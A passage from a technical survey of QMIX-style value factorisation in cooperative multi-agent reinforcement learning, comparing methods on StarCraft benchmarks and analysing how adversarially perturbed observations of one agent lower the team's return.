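The weight w is 1 for promising joint actions and a smaller number α for the rest. In the "optimistic" version, a joint action is promising if its Q_tot is below its target. In the "central" version, the current greedy joint action is promising, and so is any joint action whose target exceeds the greedy action's estimated value. A second network, without the monotonicity constraint, estimates the next-step values used in the targets. The agents still choose actions using their own utilities.

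Suppose only (A, A) in Tao and colleagues' table has full weight and α is 0.1. The fit that ranks (A, A) first then has a total weighted error of 41. QMIX's original fit has an error of 263, and any refit that still ranks A last has an error of at least 114. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a small enough α always recovers the best joint action.

Tao and colleagues dispute that guarantee and give a table for which it fails at every α. A two-by-two example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is 4 for (A, A), −12 for (B, A), and 0 for both joint actions in which agent 2 plays B. For agent 2 to prefer A, the fitted value of (B, A) must be at least that of (B, B). Setting both to −6 achieves this with the smallest loss, 72α. For agent 2 to prefer B, only the fitted value of (A, B) has to rise, to about 4, which gives a loss of less than 16α. The second fit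 has the lower loss however small α is, so agent 2 plays B.

QTRAN, from Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a plain sum of utilities. The sum must equal the joint value at the greedy joint action and must not fall below the joint value anywhere else. In Tao and colleagues' table, utilities of 4 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C meet both conditions. The sum matches the joint value for (A, A), at 8, and for (C, C), at 5, and is too high everywhere else. Both agents choose A, and the sum does not have to reproduce the −12s. Checking the conditions exactly would involve every joint action, so QTRAN instead adds penalties for violations to its loss. Rashid and colleagues report that this loss is difficult to optimise. In StarCraft, QTRAN took far longer than QMIX to do well on 2s3z and did poorly on 3s5z, another easy map.

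QPLEX builds IGM into a formula that can, in principle, represent every joint value that satisfies it. Tao and colleagues write it as

Q_tot = Σ_i max Q_i + Σ_i w_i(**h**, **a**) [ Q_i(h_i, a_i) − max Q_i ], with w_i ≥ 0

The first sum is the value of the greedy joint action. The second is zero for that action and zero or negative for all others, so no joint action can have a higher value. Because the weights depend on the whole joint action, QPLEX can lower the value of each other joint action separately.

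The same ceiling can trap QPLEX at a bad choice. Suppose that, during training on the table above, both agents come to prefer C. The value of (A, A) should be 8, but QPLEX cannot assign it more than the value of (C, C). The best available fit sets the weights for (A, A) to zero and gives both joint actions a value of 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8. With zero weights, the error at (A, A) does not change the utilities of A, so they never rise.

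Tao and colleagues call such a choice a stable point. They test a joint action by assuming it is the current greedy choice, minimising the loss under that assumption and checking whether the agents would still choose it. For QPLEX, they found tables with three stable points, only one of them optimal. They also found a case where QPLEX has two bad stable points but QMIX easily finds the best action. ResQ, another repair, adds a negative correction to a monotonic value everywhere except at the greedy action. Its only stable point is the best joint action, but other fits with zero loss lead away from that action, so training can find it and then lose it.

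Their own method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), makes QMIX-style choices in rounds. In the first round, the agents choose (C, C), worth 5. In the second, the target for each joint action is its improvement over 5, or zero if there is none. Only (A, A) now has a positive target, 3, so a monotonic fit can easily rank it first. The process stops when a round brings no improvement.

The experiments support the analysis when positive payoffs are rare or penalties are large. In random one-step games with three agents and five actions, only 5 of the 125 joint actions had positive payoffs. QMIX achieved little more than the smallest of these payoffs, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX did moderately well, and MRVF achieved the largest each time. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions had positive payoffs, and not even MRVF reached the optimum reliably. In predator-prey,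 every method did well without a penalty, but only MRVF did well with a penalty of 5. In earlier tests by Rashid and colleagues with a penalty of 2, both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN, while QMIX and QPLEX failed.

Unlike the other methods, MRVF requires each agent to know what the whole team chose in the previous round, and a network that evaluates joint actions determines when to stop. Agents that cannot communicate could not use it.

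### Removing the constraint

Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach and allowed negative weights in QMIX's mixing network. In their theory, described earlier, nearly greedy exploration pushes training away from solutions that violate IGM. They tested this on two reward tables. In the first, the reward is 12 for (A, A), −12 if only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is 12 for (A, A), 10 whenever either agent plays C, and 0 otherwise.

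The unconstrained network reproduced both tables, and its agents chose (A, A) in each game. QMIX did not choose (A, A) in either game, and in the second it chose (C, C), worth 10. QTRAN also recovered both tables. QPLEX chose correctly in both games, but its values for the other joint actions were far off. In the second game, it valued (C, C) at −790.

The proof does not cover the success on the first table, so the evidence for tables like this one comes from the experiment. The proof requires that some agent can raise the payoff by switching alone to its best action. In the first game, if both agents are playing B, either agent lowers the payoff from 0 to −12 by switching alone to A.

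In StarCraft, removing the constraint alone made QMIX much worse. Without IGM, the maximum in the training target is no longer easy to compute. Hu and colleagues replaced it with the value of the joint action the team took next, averaged over several time horizons. They also added a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. With both changes, the unconstrained version beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC maps and on three tasks in a football simulator, over five runs each. It learned more slowly than QMIX on two other maps, 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, but reached about the same performance. The same additions brought ordinary QMIX no consistent gain, so the result supports combining them with the removal of the constraint, but is little evidence for removing the constraint alone.

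### The 2020 StarCraft comparison

QMIX's reputation rests mainly on a comparison that Rashid and colleagues published in 2020, covering 14 SMAC maps. They compared QMIX with VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA, which trains the agents' policies directly using a central value network. They also tested a simple script that makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it is dead. The map names abbreviate the units, so 27m_vs_30m sets 27 Marines against 30. The table gives win rates in percent. For the learned methods, each figure is the highest median reached during the last 250,000 training steps, which slightly inflates all their results.

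| Map | QMIX | VDN | Independent | Script | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 90 | 43 |
| 1c3s5z | 97 | 91 | 21 | 81 | 31 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 42 | 1 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97 | 97 | 34 | 12 | 7 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 43 | 64 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
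| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the maps, QMIX won 65% of its battles, VDN 53%, independent learners 31% and COMA 18%. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from three maps: 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2. On the other eleven, QMIX and VDN were close, and VDN was ahead on two. Independent learners did best of all on bane_vs_bane, which has 24 agents. The script won 90% of its battles on 2s3z, the map that recurs in the attack literature, so good results there need little more than concentrated fire.

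### Why QMIX beat VDN

The results of the two-step game suggest that QMIX wins because its mixing network is nonlinear. Rashid and colleagues tested this by removing one component of QMIX at a time on three maps where its lead was large (3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2).

Adding a state-dependent bias to VDN improved it. A variant of QMIX kept such a bias but used mixing weights that did not depend on the state. It beat the improved VDN on the two harder maps but did very poorly on 3s5z. The poor result is surprising because this variant can represent everything that the improved VDN can. Neither version matched the full QMIX. Larger agent networks also helped VDN, especially deeper ones on MMM2, but not enough to catch up with QMIX.

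Next they replaced the mixing network with a single linear layer whose weights still depended on the state. This version matched QMIX on 3s5z and did worse on the other two maps, which seemed to confirm that nonlinear mixing matters. But when they plotted the functions that the full QMIX had learned, they found almost straight lines. The functions curved noticeably only near the end of a 53-step battle on 2c_vs_64zg, and never on 3s5z.

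A network with two linear layers and no nonlinearity between them recovered most of QMIX's advantage, even though it can represent exactly the same functions as a single linear layer. In a separate test, the networks had to fit random targets for four agents in ten states. The network with two linear layers learned about as fast as QMIX and faster than the network with one. So in StarCraft, the second layer helped mostly by making training easier. Adding the nonlinearity brought a small further gain on 2c_vs_64zg, and replacing it with a more strongly curved function made little difference.

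Tao and colleagues explain why nearly linear mixing is enough. On 3s_vs_5z, each of the five enemy Zealots has 150 points of health and shield, so a perfect battle earns 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. Three quarters of the reward comes from damage. Within a single step, an agent's action affects only the damage it deals itself, so one wrong choice rarely causes a sharp drop in reward.

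Even where the payoffs are not monotonic, an agent's part in the best joint action often still has the highest payoff when averaged over its partner's choices. Tao and colleagues give the example of two agents that face three enemies, A, B and C, with A already weakened. Attacking the same enemy is worth about 2, attacking different ones about 1, and attacking A adds a bonus of 0.1. If the partner chooses at random between attacking A, B or C and not attacking, then attacking A is worth 0.88 on average and attacking B or C 0.78. Both agents therefore attack A, which is also the best joint action. The numbers are illustrative and were not measured in the game, but they fit the plots of QMIX's mixing.

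### Where QMIX stands now

Later experiments produced different results from those of 2020 on several maps, often because of the training settings. When Rashid and colleagues reduced exploration over a million steps, Weighted QMIX clearly beat QMIX on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. It also learned to win on 6h_vs_8z, where QMIX failed with either exploration schedule. On corridor, only QMIX with long exploration won any battles until a redesigned second network improved Weighted QMIX's results. QMIX also came close to solving 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where its win rate in the earlier comparison had been 2%.

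Results from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Rashid and colleagues warn that results do not carry over between versions of StarCraft II. Tao and colleagues also changed the reward, because the original code counts any change in an enemy's health as positive, so a team can collect extra reward by letting shields recover and shooting them down again. Tao and colleagues dropped multi-step targets as well, because these ruined performance on 5m_vs_6m and did not measurably improve it elsewhere.

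Tao and colleagues ran their own tests under one set of rules and counted how often each method came first or last on a SMAC map. They treated methods within five percentage points of each other as tied.

| Method | Maps where best | Maps where worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

NA²Q, a more recent method, also mixes monotonically. Most of the methods designed to overcome QMIX's limits did worse than QMIX on StarCraft. Tao and colleagues traced part of Weighted QMIX's shortfall on 3s_vs_5z to its exploration method and to the design of its second network, which barely distinguished between actions. Changing both narrowed the gap. MRVF only slightly outperformed its single-round version, and Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra information that agents get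 about each other's intentions.

They also compared MRVF with MAPPO, which adapts a standard single-agent policy-gradient algorithm to teams. MAPPO's win rate usually ended lower and rose more slowly per training step, so its ranking depends partly on when training stops. On 3s_vs_5z, it needed a different network from the other maps. It also did badly in predator-prey when the penalties were large.

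SMACv2, the successor to SMAC, randomises unit types and starting positions so that a team cannot win by memorising one opening. It keeps the same reward design, so its payoffs are also nearly monotonic. MRVF collected slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2, and the two won about equally often. QMIX was therefore still competitive in StarCraft in 2026 with every tested method whose agents act on their own observations, but it fell far behind in games where one agent's mistake turns a large gain into a large loss.

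## Analysis: how one false observation lowers the team's return

A false observation can lower a QMIX team's return during execution or during training. During execution, the harm starts when the agent that receives it picks a worse action, and the mixing network is not involved. During training, the mixing network passes an error in one agent's utility on to the other agents. The table lists these effects separately.

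| What the false observation changes | When | Does the effect pass through the mixing network? |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's utilities and action | Execution | No |
| The victim's memory, and so its later actions | Execution | No |
| The situations its teammates face | Execution | No, it passes through the environment |
| The shared error and the training target | Training | Yes |
| Network weights that teammates also use | Training | The error does, but the sharing doesn't depend on it |
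| A state put together from observations | Training | Yes, through the hypernetworks |
| A joint value that someone calculates | Any time | Yes |

### When the victim's action changes

An attacker can target the victim's agent network alone. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on QMIX teams that picks an agent at random at every step and uses FGSM to lower that agent's own utility. Whether the agent then acts differently depends on how much higher the utility of its preferred action was than that of its other actions.

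Let m be the gap between the utilities of the best and the next-best valid action. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the utilities can change: a perturbation of size ε moves each of them by at most Lε. In the worst case, the best action a* loses Lε and a rival action b gains Lε. If Q_i′ is the utility computed from the false observation, then

Q_i′(a*) − Q_i′(b) ≥ (Q_i(a*) − Lε) − (Q_i(b) + Lε) ≥ m − 2Lε

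The agent therefore keeps its action whenever 2Lε < m.

Suppose the 100-feature network from the FGSM example is linear and every weight is 0.5 or −0.5. Under the L-infinity norm, L is 100 × 0.5 = 50. With a gap of 2, the action is safe for any budget below 2/(2 × 50) = 0.02. At a budget of 0.05, the shift of 2.5 can lift a rival action from 1 to 3.5, past a best action at 3. L depends on the norm, and under L2 the same network has an L of 5 and a safe budget of 0.2, which is the L2 size of a change of 0.02 in all 100 features. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) applies this idea to single agents with discrete actions by limiting the Lipschitz constant of their policy networks.

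The condition guarantees that a perturbation below the threshold won't change the agent's action, but one above it may not change the action either. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) plots how a StarCraft agent's utilities respond to each input feature. Many features, especially the agent's own health, moved the utilities of all its actions in the same direction. A false health reading that lowers every utility by 2 leaves their order unchanged. The agent's choice depends on the differences between utilities, each of which changes at a rate of at most 2L and possibly far less. Lowering the preferred action's utility, as the FGSM attack does, therefore doesn't always change the agent's choice.

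QMIX's monotonicity constraint limits neither L nor m. It governs how the joint value responds to a utility, but not how a utility responds to an observation. The gap m alone determines neither the safe budget, m/(2L), nor how much a change of action would lower the joint value. If training divided all of an agent's utilities by 10 and multiplied its mixing weights by 10, m and L would both fall tenfold, but the joint values and the safe budget would stay the same. A large mixing weight can also turn a small difference in utility into a large difference in joint value.

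The condition also assumes that the agent's recurrent memory contains no errors, but an error stored there can distort the utilities after the attacker has stopped. Suppose the error shrinks by 10% at each step. A false observation that moves the utilities by up to 1 can still move them by up to 0.59 five steps later. That could close a gap of almost 1.18 between two actions' utilities, so the victim might choose wrongly even when its current observation is true. If the attacker repeats the perturbation at every step, the errors can add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the safe budget shrinks to a tenth of its single-step value. Errors in real recurrent networks do not shrink this steadily, and some may last much longer. A wrong action can also affect later utilities, because the agent network takes the previous action as an input.

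### From a wrong action to a lower return

The payoff table that QMIX learned exactly in the two-step game shows how much reward one wrong action can lose. The team receives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose each agent has a utility of 1 for A and 3 for B, so both choose B. An attacker alters agent 1's observation so that the agent's utility for A rises to 3.5 while its utility for B stays at 3. Agent 1 now chooses A, agent 2 still chooses B, and the reward falls from 8 to 1.

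A joint value computed from the false observation would rise. Suppose the mixing function depends only on the sum of the two chosen utilities and equals 0 at a sum of 2, 1 at 4 and 8 at 6, with straight lines between these points and the last line continuing upwards. This function is monotonic and reproduces the payoff table. Before the attack, the sum is 6 and the joint value is 8. Afterwards, agent 1's chosen utility is 3.5, so the sum is 6.5 and the joint value is 9.75. But if the attacker had lowered B's utility to 0.5 and left A's at 1, agent 1 would have made the same mistake and the joint value would have fallen to 1. A monitor that flags sudden drops in Q_tot would therefore detect the second attack but miss the first.

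To estimate the damage, an analyst has to give the mixing network the victim's clean utility for the action it took. Here that utility is 1, the sum is 4 and the joint value is 1, which is correct. The estimate is less reliable in larger games. Lin and colleagues point out that the joint-value network's training assumes that agents choose their best actions, so the network predicts the reward poorly when one doesn't.

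An attacker also gains little from the mixing network when choosing which wrong action to impose on a given victim. Q_tot is monotonic in each agent's utility, so with the teammates' utilities fixed, the action with the lowest Q_tot is also the victim's lowest-utility action, except for ties. Lin and colleagues tried choosing actions by lowest Q_tot and by lowest individual utility in StarCraft and got nearly the same results, while an action policy learned from the team's actual rewards did more harm. The mixing network could still help an attacker compare victims or moments, because the drop in Q_tot depends on the mixing weights.

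*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses a mixing network to compute attacks. One of its targets is FACMAC, an algorithm that trains separate policy networks with the help of a QMIX-style joint value. The attack searches for perturbations that lower this value and also move the victims' actions far from their original ones. It gives the value a weight of only 0.01 and the change in action 0.99, partly because the value estimates may be inaccurate.

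### Why teammates do not make up for the mistake

In the example above, agent 2 could not have done better. Once agent 1 plays A, the team earns 1 if agent 2 plays B and 0 if it plays A. If the payoff for (A, A) were 2 instead of 0, agent 2 should switch to A, but it would still play B and the team would earn 1 instead of 2. Of the 7 points lost in that case, 6 would result from agent 1's action and 1 from agent 2's failure to adapt.

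No training method could recover that last point without communication. The agents act simultaneously, so agent 2's choice can depend on its own history but not on what agent 1 does in that step. Even with the full state, agent 2 would not know that agent 1's observation was false.

In later steps, teammates may notice that something has changed. In SMAC, for instance, they observe the last actions of visible allies. But they have little experience with a teammate that keeps making mistakes. Once exploration has fallen to 5%, the chance that a particular agent acts at random for ten steps in a row is 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion. The training targets also assume that every agent will take its highest-utility action at the next step. An agent whose partner keeps making mistakes therefore relies on utilities learned mostly with partners that cooperate.

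How the mistake spreads depends on the task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents travel to separate goals. One receives a false position for the other, plans a straight path that looks safe and crashes into the other agent. In the StarCraft experiments by Lin and colleagues, the attacked agent walked away from the battle and left its teammates to fight outnumbered.

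For a whole episode, the loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. Let V(s) be the return the team can expect from state s if nobody interferes, and let Q(s, **a**) be the return it can expect if it takes joint action **a** and nobody interferes afterwards. These are true averages and not the networks' estimates. If the agents have no memory, then

lost return = average of Σ_t γ^t [ V(s_t) − Q(s_t, **a**_t) ]

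where the states and actions come from the attacked episode. The formula holds because Q(s_t, **a**_t) equals, on average, r_t + γV(s_(t+1)). The V terms then cancel from one step to the next, leaving V(s_0) minus the return the team actually received. A step at which the false observation changes no action adds nothing. If an attack changes 12 decisions and each change costs 0.5, the team loses 6 points before discounting. Some terms can even be negative, because a learned policy isn't perfect and an imposed action may happen to be better.

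### How a false observation spreads during training

In training, one agent's false observation can change what its teammates learn even if their own observations are true. Suppose that in some state Q_tot = Q_1 + 2Q_2, the chosen actions have utilities of 2 and 3, and the target is 8. The joint value is also 8, so the error is zero and training changes nothing. A false observation now raises agent 2's utility to 4 and the joint value to 10. The gradients of the squared error are

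for Q_1: 2 × (10 − 8) × 1 = 4

for Q_2: 2 × (10 − 8) × 2 = 8

Gradient descent lowers both utilities. If it could adjust them directly with a step size of 0.05, Q_1 would fall from 2 to 1.8 and Q_2 from 4 to 3.6. Q_1 falls even though agent 1's observation was true and its utility needed no correction. If agent 1's next-best action has a utility of 1.9, agent 1 would then prefer that action, even when every observation is true.

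VDN also spreads the error equally among the agents. Independent learners have no joint error to share, so a false observation affects their teammates' learning mainly through the victim's behaviour.

The same error also changes the mixing weights. In the example, its gradient is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for the weight on Q_1 and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 for the weight on Q_2. Training therefore adjusts the hypernetworks to lower both weights in that state, which changes how strongly each agent later learns from it.

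A false observation also affects the target for the preceding step, because that target includes the next joint value. If the observation raises agent 2's best next utility by 1 and the mixing weight is 2, the next joint value rises by 2 and the target by 1.98 at γ = 0.99. Training then raises both agents' utilities at the preceding step, and later updates carry the error further back. The agents' memories also carry it forward, because the algorithm replays each stored episode from the beginning. With a replay memory of 5,000 episodes and a batch of 32 after each new episode, the algorithm trains on the corrupted episode 32 times on average.

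A false observation can also affect the victim's teammates through shared parameters. When all agents use one network, each update combines the gradients from every agent's input, so a gradient computed from the victim's false observation changes the weights its teammates use. The agents' identity numbers don't prevent this, because the agents still share weights. This would also happen without a mixing network, for example among independent learners that share parameters.

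In SMAC, the simulator supplies the true state, so a false observation does not alter the hypernetworks' input. A team that trains on real equipment may not have access to the true state, and its designers might construct a state from the agents' observations instead. The false observation could then raise the weight on Q_2 from 2 to 3 and Q_2 itself to 4. The joint value would be 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, and the gradients would grow to 12 for Q_1 and 36 for Q_2.

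Rashid and colleagues suggest another arrangement for teams with limited communication, in which the mixing network would act as a manager that receives only utilities from the agents and sends gradients back. The manager would have no observations to check a suspicious utility against. An attacker who poisons the rewards would affect training even more directly, because the reward is part of every target.

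### What theory says about false observations

Formal work on false observations began with a single agent and mostly concerns execution. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false state ŝ from an allowed set. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment still transitions from s. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the robustness gap as the difference between a policy's value without an adversary and its value under the most damaging one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves that, under the most damaging adversary, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

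Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the model to teams. They assume a shared reward, finitely many states and actions, and one adversary per agent. Each adversary knows the true state and shows its agent any state from an allowed set, which always includes the true one. Each agent chooses its action using only the state it is currently shown. An attack on a single agent is a special case in which the other agents' sets contain only the true state. QMIX agents instead receive local observations, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that attacks on teams therefore perturb observations rather than states.

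If the adversaries' behaviour were fixed, the model would be an ordinary Dec-POMDP with unreliable sensors, but these adversaries adapt to the agents' policy. For any fixed policy, a most damaging set of adversaries exists, because finding it is an ordinary decision problem with the sign of the reward reversed.

Han and colleagues use a game with two agents, two actions and two states. The team earns 1 in state 1 if the agents choose the same action, and in state 2 if they choose different ones. Matching actions always switch the state, and different actions leave it unchanged. The adversaries can show the agents either state at any time. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a team that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100.

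| Team's policy | Return from state 1 and state 2, no adversary | Return from state 1 and state 2, worst adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Match in state 1, differ in state 2 | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Always differ | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 and 49.75 | 50.25 and 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

The team can carry out the first policy if agent 1 ignores its observation and always plays A, while agent 2 plays A in state 1 and B in state 2. An adversary then reduces the team's return from 100 to 0 just by showing agent 2 the wrong state at every step.

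No policy is best in both states. To guarantee 100 in state 2, the agents must choose different actions whatever the adversaries show them. But they will then also choose different actions in state 1, which earns them nothing there, while random play would earn 50. This dilemma arises only because both agents are open to attack. If the designers knew that only agent 2 was at risk, agent 2 could always play A and agent 1 could adapt its action to the state. The team would then earn 100 from either state, whatever agent 2 observed.

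The result undermines the justification for QMIX's deterministic agents. Rashid and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal policy exists as long as the environment is not adversarial. In this game, each of the 16 deterministic policies does worse than random play in at least one of the two states.

Han and colleagues also use an example to argue that a robust Nash equilibrium need not exist. In such an equilibrium, no agent could raise the return from any state by changing its own policy, and no adversary could lower it. Their example does not support the claim, because random play is such an equilibrium in it. If one agent chooses at random, the chance of matching is one half whatever the other does, and false observations make no difference.

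A simpler game shows that the theorem is nevertheless correct. Suppose the state never changes and only agent 1's action matters, with A earning 1 in state 1 and B earning 1 in state 2. Always playing A guarantees 100 in state 1, and always playing B does the same in state 2, so an equilibrium would have to give 100 in both states. But the adversary can show either state at any time, so agent 1 would have to respond to each observation with A in state 1 and B in state 2, which is impossible because it can't tell which state it is in.

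Han and colleagues propose the weaker goal of maximising the worst-case return averaged over the possible starting states. They prove that a policy achieving this always exists under their assumptions. In the matching game, always differing is such a policy if play always starts in state 2, but always matching does better if play starts in state 1.

He and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about equilibria. They also give every agent an adversary, and they assume:

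- bounded rewards;
- finitely many states and actions;
- rewards and transition probabilities that do not change over time;
- a one-to-one match, in each true state, between the adversary's actions and the false states they produce;
- a reward that all agents share.

From these assumptions, they show that each state has a unique optimal value and that a robust equilibrium exists, though it may involve random choices. They extend both results to agents that use a fixed number of past observations, which are closer to QMIX's recurrent agents.

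The existence claim needs a stronger assumption. The one-to-one condition applies to each true state separately, so a deterministic adversary can still show state 1 in both states. He and colleagues wrongly infer from the condition that such an adversary only rearranges the states. The simple game above meets all five conditions but has no equilibrium. Its optimal values exist, and both are 100, but to reach them the agent would need a different policy in each true state, and it can't tell the states apart. Han and colleagues describe a case without this problem, in which the adversary always relabels the states in the same one-to-one way. The game is then equivalent to an ordinary one with new labels.

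### A bound on the lost value

Guo and colleagues relate the lost value to how much the agents' action probabilities change. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. If D is the sum of the n agents' divergences between the true state and the false one, then

|V(s) − V_adv(s)| ≤ C · max √D, with C = √(2n) · R_max / (1 − γ)²

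V is the team's value without an attack, V_adv is its value under attack, and R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The maximum runs over the allowed false states. The bound has no term for memory, and it assumes that the reward is bounded, that the agents choose their actions independently, and that their policies are functions of the state.

The proof first considers a single step. If the joint action distribution changes by a total variation distance of d, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than d, the expected reward changes by at most 2R_max · d. A similar limit applies to the value of the next state. Adding up the effects over all future steps gives

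|V(s) − V_adv(s)| ≤ 2R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

with d now the largest distance that any allowed false state can cause. The joint distance is at most the sum of the individual agents' distances, and standard inequalities convert that sum into KL divergences. The single-agent paper from 2020 has a bound of the same kind, stated in terms of total variation.

The KL version of the bound is of little use for QMIX, because a greedy agent gives one action a probability of 1 and all others 0. D is therefore zero if the false observation leaves the agent's action unchanged and infinite if the action changes, in which case the bound doesn't limit the loss at all. The policies that Guo and colleagues attack have a similar problem when they act without noise, because each outputs a single continuous action.

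The total variation version stays finite, but it is too loose to help. When a greedy victim's action changes, d is 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000 R_max. Every value lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so the loss cannot exceed 200 R_max anyway. For a team of five agents with random policies, the KL bound improves on that limit only if D is below 2 × (1 − γ)²/5 = 0.00004. If one agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, this allows each probability to shift by less than half a percentage point.

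Guo and colleagues also describe the loss as positively correlated with the change in actions, and use this to justify attacks that change actions as much as possible. But an upper limit on the loss cannot establish a correlation, because swapping two actions that earn the same return does not reduce the return, however large D is.

For a greedy team, the gap condition gives a more useful guarantee. If 2Lε is below m at every step the team can reach, and L accounts for errors carried in memory, the perturbation never changes an agent's action and the team loses no return. If the condition fails at any step, the victim may still choose correctly, but neither version of the bound is tighter than the limit set by the range of possible rewards.

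## Attack experiments on one agent's observations

### One Stalker in a team of five

Lin and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2020, attacking one of the two Stalkers in a trained QMIX team on the map 2s3z. At every step, the attacker could falsify any of that Stalker's 96 observation features, which range from −1 to 1, but could not interfere with the other four agents. Without an attack, the team won 99.8% of its battles according to the paper's results and 98.9% according to its abstract. The strongest attack reduced the win rate to 0%.

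The attacker first works out which of the victim's actions would hurt the team most, then changes the victim's observation until that action has the highest utility.

For the first step, Lin and colleagues used single-agent reinforcement learning. The teammates' networks no longer change after training, so the attacker can treat them as part of the environment, like the enemy units. A deep Q-network learns which victim actions lead to the lowest total reward. Training it requires many battles with the trained team, but no access to the victim's weights.

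To see how much harm the actions do by themselves, Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker directly for 500 games per method. The table compares the learned policy with three simpler rules.

| Rule for the Stalker's actions | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Random available action | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest joint value | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest utility | 10.52 | 1.00% |
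| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with a penalty for hard targets | 9.35 | 0% |

One version of the attack passed the utility of each available action through the mixing network to find the action with the lowest joint value. This did no better than choosing the action with the lowest utility. Because the mixing network is monotonic, both methods choose the same action except when there are ties. The win rates under the two methods differed by about two battles in 500.

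Random play by the Stalker reduces the team's reward by 8.90 points, compared with 10.65 for the most harmful policy. It also removes 96.4 of the 99.8 percentage points of win rate. The main reason is that 2s3z pits five units against an identical team of five. In a simple model where every surviving unit destroys enemies at the same constant rate, five units beat four and have three left at the end. Win rates on 2s3z are therefore a poor measure of how well an attacker chooses actions, because the team loses if almost any one of its units stops helping.

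The reward distinguishes the rules better, though part of its drop is the lost bonus for winning. On this map, where the enemy units have 770 points of health and shield, that bonus is worth 3.9 of the maximum reward of 20.

In replays, the Stalker under the lowest-utility rule walks out of the enemy's sight and stays there, even after its team is dead. Under the learned policies, it also hides at first, but when its team is nearly beaten, it approaches the enemy and usually dies too. It sometimes lures teammates along.

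The learned policies may have the Stalker die because the team is rewarded when enemy shields recover, a reward that Tao and colleagues removed. The battle continues as long as one ally is alive, so a Stalker in hiding would keep earning this reward for its team until time ran out. If this explanation is right, some of the learned policies' advantage comes from ending the battle sooner and would disappear under a corrected reward.

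### From a target action to a false observation

Untargeted FGSM, the simplest way to falsify the observation, does not specify a replacement for the victim's preferred action. The team kept 28.7% of its wins under this attack, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random. Suppose the Stalker's utilities are 5 for shooting one enemy, 4.8 for shooting another and 1 for walking away. A small drop in the first utility makes the Stalker shoot the other enemy, which may hardly hurt the team. A random choice would make it walk away much more often.

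Lin and colleagues therefore turned to targeted attacks. Their iterative version of FGSM perturbs the observation in repeated steps to raise the utility of a chosen action. When the target was the lowest-utility action, the attack reduced the reward to 11.63 and the win rate to 7.33%, slightly less damage than random actions do. It did less damage with the learned policy's targets because it made the agent choose them less often. Many features move all the utilities in the same direction, so raising the target's utility often raises other actions' utilities too.

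Their best method adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential features instead of all of them. Their version changes two features at a time. For a target action t and features i and j, it computes

A = ∂Q_t/∂x_i + ∂Q_t/∂x_j

B = Σ_(k≠t) ( ∂Q_k/∂x_i + ∂Q_k/∂x_j )

A is the pair's effect on the target action's utility, and B is its total effect on the other actions' utilities. If A and B have opposite signs, the pair's score is −A·B. Otherwise it is zero. The attack takes the pair with the highest score and moves both features by a step θ, upwards if A is positive and downwards if it is negative. It repeats this until the victim chooses the target action or the attempts run out.

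Changing two features at once can raise the target's utility and lower the rivals' total even when changing either feature alone cannot. Suppose that raising one feature changes the target's utility at a rate of 2 and the rivals' total at a rate of 3, while for a second feature the rates are −1 and −5. Each feature alone moves both quantities in the same direction. Raising both features gives A = 1 and B = −2, so the target's utility rises while the rivals' total falls. With 96 features, there are 4,560 pairs to score at each iteration.

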